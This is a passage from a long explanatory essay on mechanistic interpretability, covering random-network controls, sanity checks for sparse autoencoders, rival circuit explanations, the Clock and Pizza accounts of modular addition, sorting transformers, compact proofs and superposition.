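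Restricting the map to linear functions, which only take weighted sums, removes this guarantee. One linear map, which reads x₁ from h₃ and x₂ from h₁ − h₃ and leaves h₂ alone, agrees on only 12 of the 16 swaps. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks don't. The restricted test may therefore reject true hypotheses as well as false ones that an unrestricted test might accept.

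### Finding structure where nothing was learned

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested a very large number of places without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends an equivalent control for neural networks, in which researchers apply the same method to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be false. Unlike neuroscientists, AI researchers can make as many of these controls as they want.

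Sutter and colleagues ran this kind of control on Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The hypothesised algorithm finds the repeated name and answers with the other one. Using a complicated map, they matched this algorithm with 100% accuracy to untrained models of every size they tested. The models gave no sensible answers before the intervention, so much of the solution must have come from the map.

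Linear maps were a better test. In a model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and they came close to perfect agreement only at the end of training, whereas the complicated map was nearly perfect from the start.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 random versions of each model. One experiment used BERT, an older language model from Google, and 1,000 film reviews. Probes on every layer predicted whether a review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. A random network still has different activations for "excellent" and "awful", so a probe can learn to tell them apart.

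When the probes instead predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions. In a third experiment, probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, which fell to about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than that, so training had added some information about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

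The statistical test behind these results is simple:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions with random weights. Another language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the highlighted words in other texts were the ones that activated the feature. Its scores on this test were similar for trained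 and random networks in many settings, especially with the larger models. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

But the features themselves differed. In random networks they mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in later layers, where the features of trained networks responded to a wider range. A feature that activates on one word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing about that word. Heap and colleagues therefore see a problem with the scores and don't conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless.

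In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. One version had a dictionary of fixed random directions. In another, training could adjust the directions only slightly, and in a third, the inputs that activated each feature were chosen at random. The table compares these restricted autoencoders with fully trained ones.

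| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of features predict their activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few features identify known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely changing features edits the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. As with the simulated 6502, researchers knew the right answer, and a good score on the usual measure was poor evidence that the method had found it.

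A high score is weak evidence when a random network, or a partly random method, can reach nearly the same score, though a feature or a probe's result in a trained model could still be correct.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Researchers may find too many explanations of how a network works, even when it has definitely learned its task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each.

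They first deleted units and connections in every possible combination. In 85 cases, the remaining circuit still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then tried to describe each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, and kept every description consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 such descriptions, or about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for units that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

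The 45,543 descriptions are less varied than one might expect from so large a number. For one circuit in a similar network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 descriptions. In the first, the last unit computes "not P", where P is one of the two units before it. In the second, it computes "Q and not P", where Q is the other. The outputs of these gates differ only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens on a normal input. Only an intervention could produce that case, and our hypotheses about the −1 differed in a similar way. The 159 matches are more troubling, because they had already passed the interventions.

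Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit descriptions went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit description. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained random networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

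It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, and a language model also has to do many things at once. But the decline stopped at four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked on the training images. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models to explain why it would.

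Redundancy is one cause. In the network with two copies of X, a circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't help. But if we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the explanation that includes both. We knew which interventions to try here, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that finding the right ones in a large network is an unsolved problem.

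### How to choose between explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes remedies that depend on the cause of the problem. If the method is so flexible that it can fit almost anything, researchers should restrict it, for example by using simpler probes. If the network has redundant parts, they should try more kinds of intervention. In either case they should compare the result with suitable controls, report how uncertain it is, and describe all the explanations that still fit the evidence instead of picking one. Much of this takes little compute, since researchers can shuffle the labels or randomise a single block of layers without retraining the model. The proposals don't apply to exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses.

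Scientists in other fields also choose between theories that fit the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw criteria for this choice from the philosophy of science. They note that two teams had published seemingly valid explanations of the same model with incompatible mechanisms.

One of their criteria, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score:

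score = log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the score. "Count the ones; subtract two if both inputs are 1" does well by this standard. If we change "subtract two" to "subtract three", the prediction for (1, 1) is wrong. If we add that h₃ stores a spare copy of x₁, the explanation gets longer but fits the outputs no better, so deleting the claim about h₃ raises the score.

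Such criteria rule out some explanations but may not leave just one. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that anyone should reject an explanation because it involves one more unit than an entirely different one.

Perhaps we don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a case where patching activated normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresented the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied that the explanation still let people predict and control the network. Physicists also use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

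The comparison with physics works only if the rival explanations predict the same result for everything we might do to the network. The OR hypothesis and the counting hypothesis are equally good for someone who never changes the hidden layer and only wants to know whether the output is above ½. But someone who plans to change h₂, or to feed y into another network, needs to know whether the result will be 0 or −1. People often want explanations of language models so that they can change the models.

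### What philosophers ask of a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies philosophers' accounts of scientific explanation to neural networks. It draws on Carl Craver, Peter Machamer and others, whose idea of a mechanism is close to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition, described earlier. Even a perfectly accurate description of a regularity does not explain it unless it shows how causes produce the regularity. By this standard, the table of activations describes the exclusive-or network without explaining it, and so does a successful probe.

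James Woodward's work on causation connects explanation with intervention. If we know which parts are responsible for a phenomenon, we should also know how altering those parts would change it. This is why interchange interventions matter even when they would never occur in the network's normal use.

Williams and colleagues also defend the study of behaviour, which interpretability researchers sometimes treat as inferior to looking inside. Researchers have to establish what a phenomenon is before they can explain it, and the way a system fails can reveal its algorithm, as in Tim Coe's work on the Pentium, which started from only wrong answers.

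Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a mechanistic explanation to refer to things that really exist inside the network and to give a continuous chain of causes from input to output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

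The explanation "Count the ones; subtract two if both inputs are 1" correctly predicts all four outputs of the other exclusive-or network from earlier, but nothing in that network counts the ones. The explanation is therefore behaviourally faithful to the network but not explanatorily faithful.

Researchers disagree about whether a network has one true explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that it does. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and think the best division depends on what people want to do. Biologists, after all, study molecules, cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level.

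Williams and colleagues are right that descriptions at different levels can all be true. A 6502 processor can be described as transistors, as gates or as an adder, and engineers switch between these descriptions as needed. But explanations at the same level can still contradict each other. "Checks its own count" and "checks the inputs separately" are claims about the same two units, and at most one can be true because they predict different outputs for the same swap.

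### Five tests for an explanation

These requirements and the ways the methods failed suggest five tests for any claim to know how a network does something. The right-hand column applies them to the explanation that, in the exclusive-or network, h₁ counts the ones and h₂ measures how far the sum exceeds one.

| Test | Question | Exclusive-or network |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Which inputs does the explanation cover? | All four, and also fractions between 0 and 1 |
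| Parts | Does each part have a stated function? | Yes, and h₃ has none because the output ignores it |
| Derivation | Does the behaviour follow from the parts and their connections? | Yes, by arithmetic |
| Intervention | Does the explanation correctly predict what happens when someone changes a part? | Yes, exactly, in all 32 swaps |
| Rivals | Has anyone ruled out other explanations that fit? | Checking the count fails 6 swaps, and OR but not AND fails 12 if we use exact outputs |

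Explanations can pass these tests to different degrees. One may work very well, but only on a narrow set of prompts, or predict the direction of a change but not its size. Researchers also need a baseline, since correctly predicting the effects of 90% of interventions means little if the same method does as well on a random network.

A printout of the weights would do well on four of the five criteria. It covers every input, determines the network's behaviour, lets us predict the effect of every intervention exactly, and leaves no doubt about the arithmetic. It would do badly on the fifth because it doesn't identify the function of any part.

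## Has any trained network been explained as fully as a sorting algorithm?

The exclusive-or network does well on these tests, but a network that got its weights from training is harder to explain. The best-known attempt concerns a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours.

On a clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113, or "mod 113", similarly keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. So 100 + 20 gives 7, since 120 is 113 + 7.

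### Adding by turning a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP units on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the others right, which is the grokking described earlier. Anyone can check the trained network's answers by running every pair, but this doesn't show how the network computes them.

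Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number a on a circle, at k × a/113 of a full turn from the start, where k is a whole number called the frequency. If k = 14, the number 100 goes to 1,400/113 of a turn, which is 44/113 after dropping the complete turns. The number 20 goes to 54/113. Adding the two rotations gives 98/113 of a turn, which is the position of 7, because 14 × 7 = 98, and 7 is the remainder when 100 + 20 is divided by 113. The method works because adding 113 to a number adds k complete turns, which leaves its position on the circle unchanged.

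The network stores the two coordinates of each point, a cosine and a sine, instead of the angle itself. If we write w for 2πk/113, school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the combined rotation:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, the network turns back by c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

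For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this last step is a weighted sum and the output weights can do it. The network adds up the results for several frequencies:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and every cosine is 1. Because 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, no other answer makes every cosine 1.

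Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, with somewhat different weights. The scores below for 100 + 20 are calculated with equal weights.

| Answer c | a + b − c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 113 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 112 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 23 | 97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

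The right answer, 7, scores well above 23, the highest-scoring wrong answer. With only the frequency k = 14, the wrong answer 15 would score 0.998, almost as much as 7. Each frequency gives different wrong answers scores close to that of the right one, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer from all of them.

### The evidence for rotations

Only six frequencies had more than negligible strength in the network's embedding, and the later layers used five of them. Of the 512 MLP units, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. The score formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

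Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. The "ten directions" in the table are the directions in the MLP layer that the output weights use to get the sine and cosine for each of the five frequencies.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 units with formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the ten directions | Falls by 50% |
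| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Remove the ten directions | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

These results are strong, because a wrong account of which parts matter would have made the network worse. But the network's improvement when researchers replaced it with their explanation is a little odd. The other 5% of the variation must come from something the explanation leaves out, and on balance that missing part slightly harms the network's performance.

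Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training, by measuring how much saved versions of the network relied on the five frequencies. The rotation method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data and developed gradually, although the error on new pairs did not drop sharply until about 9,400.

### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks solve the same task differently. They called the method above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and they thought the attention layer did this multiplication. So they also trained a network, mod 59, whose attention was fixed and could not multiply.

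According to Zhong and colleagues, this network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both come to 4, and both midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other pair that adds up to 4 also has its midpoint on that line, so the line gives the answer. The lines cut the circle into slices, hence the name Pizza. For one frequency, the two methods produce these scores:

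Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the method's weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7, and 2 is opposite 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method can't distinguish the two sums. On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are.

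The two explanations therefore predict different mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network with just one of its circles, its accuracy was 33% overall and zero for certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91%, because each circle fails for different values of a − b. The ordinary transformer's accuracy didn't depend on a − b, and it reached 100% with three circles. For single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula 75%.

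This looked like a clear case of two trained networks with the same task and different algorithms, much like the two exclusive-or networks.

### Were there ever two algorithms?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. It compares this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a small group, and only 10 is in both groups.

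A prime such as 113 has no factors except 1 and itself, so the networks use approximate groups. The units for one frequency respond when the answer is in a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By McCracken and colleagues' formula, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer mod 113 scores more than 0.4 above every other answer. Each frequency adds at most 1 to the score. For a modulus of a million, twelve frequencies are enough for a lead in the same proportion. This fits the small number of frequencies that earlier researchers found.

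The unified account covers more networks partly because it leaves out more detail. Similarly, "repeatedly compare items and rearrange them" describes both insertion sort and merge sort but doesn't specify how many comparisons either needs. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this, describing a template that networks can carry out in different ways.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later challenged the difference between the Clock and the Pizza more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and, for each frequency, plotted the sums that go into the MLP units before ReLU. The sums from the supposed Clock network formed the same filled disc as those from the Pizza network. They then compared 703 trained networks and found that ordinary and fixed attention gave almost indistinguishable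 results. They concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

Most of Nanda and colleagues' explanation still holds. The network represents numbers as points on circles, uses a few frequencies and produces scores that peak at the right sum. The dispute is about the middle of the computation, where the network combines the points for the inputs a and b into one sum. Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP units with formulas that contain products of waves, but McCracken and colleagues found that units in the first MLP layer add a wave for a to a wave for b before applying ReLU.

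A network that only adds can still end up with a product. If it adds u and v and then squares the result, it gets

(u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v²

and the middle term contains the product that the trigonometry needs. ReLU isn't a square, but it bends the sum in a similar way. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested this on a network with no attention at all. After training it with ReLU, they replaced ReLU with squaring, and it still answered every question correctly. When they used cubing instead, which bends positive and negative sums in opposite directions, accuracy fell below 4%.

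He and colleagues call their account a "full mechanistic interpretation", and it is the most complete so far. One unit's output is mostly noise, but the noise from units with evenly spread starting angles cancels out, like errors in a large vote. They proved that for inputs x and y and modulus p, the score of each answer is proportional to

−1 + p/2 (if the answer is x + y) + p/4 (if it is 2x) + p/4 (if it is 2y)

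where all the sums are mod p. For 3 + 5 mod 23, the right answer, 8, gets 10.5. The answers 6 and 10 get 4.75 each, and everything else gets −1. The formula thus identifies the network's runners-up, which nobody could have worked out from its correct answers alone.

They also explain where the frequencies come from. Each unit starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which grow at different rates during training. The one that starts out strong and well aligned with the output weights soon dominates the unit.

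The proof covers an idealised network that squares its sums and has perfectly balanced units. The main experiments by He and colleagues used 512 units for a problem with only 529 possible inputs. They note that training doesn't need that many units, but that having them makes the explanation much clearer. McCracken and colleagues list questions that remain open even for this task, including how many units each frequency needs and why a one-hidden-layer network without a trainable embedding uses every frequency while one with an embedding uses only a few.

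### A transformer made from a sorting program

We can start with a transformer that sorts using an algorithm we already know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The program must be written in RASP, a small language designed around the operations transformers can perform.

*TracrBench* (2024) includes a sorting program in RASP. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so the program has no loop. For each item, it counts how many others are smaller, then moves the item to the position with that number, counting from zero. In the list 5, 2, 4, 1, the counts are 3, 1, 2 and 0, so the output is 1, 2, 4, 5. Two equal items would have the same count and go to the same position, so the program first adds to each item a tiny amount that increases with its position in the list. This also makes the sort stable.

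We can explain the resulting transformer as fully as the program, since the compiler put every part there for a known reason. It is mainly used to test interpretability methods, as the 6502 was used to test those of neuroscience. But a method that works on a compiled transformer may not work on a trained one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that compiled transformers have all-or-nothing attention and contain only the parts the program needs. It also describes a collection of 86 compiled programs that are meant to be more realistic.

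Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewriting small trained transformers as RASP programs. They then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough to do the task. They often recovered a short, readable program, at least from transformers that also worked on inputs longer than those in training.

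### Transformers that learned to sort

A transformer trained to sort usually outputs one number at a time, so at each step it has to find the next larger number in the list. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports an earlier finding by McDougall that one attention layer can do much of this, with each number attending mainly to the next larger one.

Networks trained to sort do not all work the same way. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained many two-layer transformers on lists of 16 different numbers, varying only the random starting weights. Every network learned to sort such lists with perfect measured accuracy. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks sorted as well as before, and the others got almost no lists right.

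The networks that needed both attention layers also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly. Those that used only one did not, and they even failed on lists of the usual length if the numbers were consecutive, such as 40 to 55 in shuffled order.

Ordinary testing would hardly ever reveal this. There are about 10²⁵ ways to choose 16 numbers from 1 to 256, and only 241 of them are consecutive. Training used about 250 million random lists, which would almost certainly not include one of these. In longer lists, neighbouring values are closer together, so the rare case becomes common. TimSort's bug stayed hidden for a similar reason.

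Gatmiry and colleagues can explain much of the difference. In a single-stage network, attention spreads over about 3.6 candidate numbers on average, and the later layers have to pick the right one, which is harder when the candidates are close together. In a two-stage network, each attention layer concentrates on about 1.5 numbers. The first layer handles most of the small gaps between neighbouring values, and the second handles the large ones.

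For gaps in between, Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the first layer's output helps determine how far up the second layer searches. To test this, they forced the first layer to attend to a number of their choice. As they had predicted, the second layer then usually attended to a number between the current one and the chosen one. This didn't hold when the chosen number was very close to the current one, and when it was very far away, the second layer's attention no longer tracked it. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and they say much less about the MLP layers.

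The researchers could also steer training towards either method by changing the starting weights. With equal starting weights in both layers, 26% of the networks used two stages. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero. Using both layers isn't always better, since networks that relied on one attention layer performed better on long lists in the simpler task of finding the smallest number.

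### Using an explanation to prove something

We can also judge an explanation by what it lets us prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had one attention head and no MLP layer, and on average they gave the right answer for 99.92% of lists.

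Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. In the list 10, 60, 57, 3, the number 60 gets about 98% of the attention. In the harder list 59, 59, 60, 59, it still gets 53%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

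The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

A shorter proof uses the network's structure. Suppose we want to know whether the network scores 60 higher than some wrong answer for the list 10, 60, 57, 3. Because the head takes a weighted average, we can add up one term for each number in the list and check the sign of the total. If 60 scores higher when we replace the 57 with another 10, and also when we replace the 10 with another 57, it must score higher for the original list, whose total is halfway between the other two. (The order of the numbers has a small effect, and the proof allows for the worst case.) So we only need to check lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last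 number and one other. There are only about 87,000 such combinations.

Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. They replace most of the detailed attention scores with the rule that larger numbers get more attention, and assume the worst case for anything the rule leaves out.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
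| Cubic | The structure of the attention head | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention grows with the size of the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank | Also a simple approximation to the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |

With a bound of 70.2%, the proof can't rule out mistakes on the other lists, though the network may still get them right. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof, and the shorter ones generally gave weaker bounds. But among proofs of the same length, the bounds were better for networks that followed the simple attention rule more closely. A proof can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is, because a vague or mistaken explanation leaves more to worst-case assumptions, which lowers the bound.

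The amount of computing saved grows quickly with longer lists. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and proved an accuracy of 88.4%.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using compact proofs to evaluate any causal explanation of a network, however researchers arrived at it. They cite later uses of the method, including work by Wu and colleagues on networks that learn group operations, such as modular addition.

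### Why small errors stop the proofs

An explanation that is 99% right can give a bound well below 99%, because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 10,000 tiny unexplained effects each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and change the lead by about 1. If they all point the same way, they change it by 100. A proof has to allow for a change of 100 unless it shows why the effects can't all point the same way.

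Gross and colleagues had this problem in their very small network. Its attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and the product is close to a simple rule. When they approximated each table by a simple rule before multiplying, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In another proof, using a cruder limit on a part that barely affects the output reduced the bound from 63% to about 0.0003%.

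With one attention layer, researchers can avoid some of this by multiplying the tables first and approximating only the result. In a deep network, nonlinear steps such as ReLU separate the tables, and errors from each layer feed into the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens rather than guarantees.

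### How the explanations compare

The table applies the five tests to the trained networks that researchers have explained best.

| Test | Modular addition | Sorting 16 numbers | Largest of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | All pairs | Lists of the trained length; some networks also handle longer ones | All lists |
| Parts | Known for the circles and most units | Known for the attention layers, less so for the rest | Known |
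| Derivation | Proved for an idealised network | Partly a hypothesis | Proves up to 95.3% accuracy, when the true figure is 99.92% |
| Intervention | Removing the five frequencies ruins the answers; removing the rest helps | Redirecting attention often has the predicted effect | Removing the effect of position changes almost nothing |
| Rivals | Researchers disagreed for years about the middle step | Removing a layer separates the two methods | All 151 networks behave alike |

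None of these explanations is as complete as the one for insertion sort, where a few sentences cover every list of every length. The explanation of modular addition comes closest as a description of an algorithm, and a programmer could implement the method. The explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers comes closest as the basis for a proof, but that proof needs millions of operations and leaves nearly 5% of lists uncovered.

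These were also favourable cases. Each network does one thing, so researchers didn't have to separate its mechanism from thousands of others. They knew the right answer to every input before they looked inside. The mathematics was familiar too. Once Nanda and colleagues saw waves in the weights, they could look for trigonometric identities, just as Tim Coe could look for a known method of division in the Pentium's mistakes. Even so, Nanda and colleagues write that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

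The small number of possible inputs may matter less than it seems. There are 64²⁰ lists of 20 numbers, far too many to test, but Gross and colleagues still proved something about all of them. They could do so because "largest" has an exact definition and what they couldn't explain was small enough to bound.

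## How far have language models been broken down into parts with known functions?

A language model uses the same weights to add, translate and write poems, so to explain one of these abilities, researchers first have to find the parts that produce it.

Olah compares this to understanding a compiled program, which has no variable names and whose memory is a long row of bits. To work out what a variable means, programmers must first find which bits belong to it. This is usually manageable, because processors handle memory in bytes and programs tend to keep one thing in each byte.

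Olah hoped for something similar in neural networks. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to give each neuron one feature, meaning a property that the network represents. If every neuron had one feature, every weight would connect two features, and people could read the weights one at a time. Some neurons in early image models did seem to have one feature, responding to curves or to cars. But the best-known exception responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. When Anthropic studied a small one-layer language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, Cammarata recalls, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

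### More features than neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how much of A is present, a later layer multiplies the two activations by A's two numbers and adds the results. If only A is active, this gives 1. The same calculation for B and C gives −0.5 each, which ReLU turns into zeros. Two neurons can therefore represent three features without error when only one is active at a time. If A and B are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both features come out at half their strength. This method works well only if features are rarely active together, which is true of most properties of text. Layers with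 thousands of neurons have room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

The first neuron's activation rises for A and falls for B and C, which may have nothing in common. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that they can also have other causes. For example, if two neurons hold f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, each responds to both features. This isn't superposition, because there are only as many features as neurons, and half the sum of the two activations gives f₁ exactly.

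### Separating the features

If features overlap, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all the feature strengths)

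Training sets the weights E and D and the constants b and c. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, of length 1. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features. Researchers choose λ, which controls the balance between the two penalties.

In the example above, suppose only B is active and λ is 0.2. A dictionary that contains the true directions can describe the activations with a single feature. The loss is lowest when that feature's strength is 0.9, which gives 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19. A dictionary with only the two neurons' own directions and their opposites needs two features, and its loss is at least 0.25. So training favours the true directions, although the penalty also makes the autoencoder assign B a strength of 0.9 instead of the correct 1.

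The loss has no term for what a feature means, so people or other language models name the features afterwards by looking at texts that activate them. The features found also depend on choices unrelated to the language model. In an experiment on Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features.

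The copies were also poor at first. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations with one autoencoder's output usually made a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers often made the damage look smaller by reporting it on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0. The first is much worse, because the loss gets harder to reduce as it falls. Tracing a computation through several layers takes several autoencoders, which could do still more damage.

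In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported results from testing autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team found that an ordinary linear probe on the activations worked almost perfectly, even on new kinds of prompts, while probes that used a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new prompts. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on a Stanford website, cites a similar result from AxBench, a benchmark for finding concepts in a model and steering its output, where even simple baselines outperformed autoencoders.

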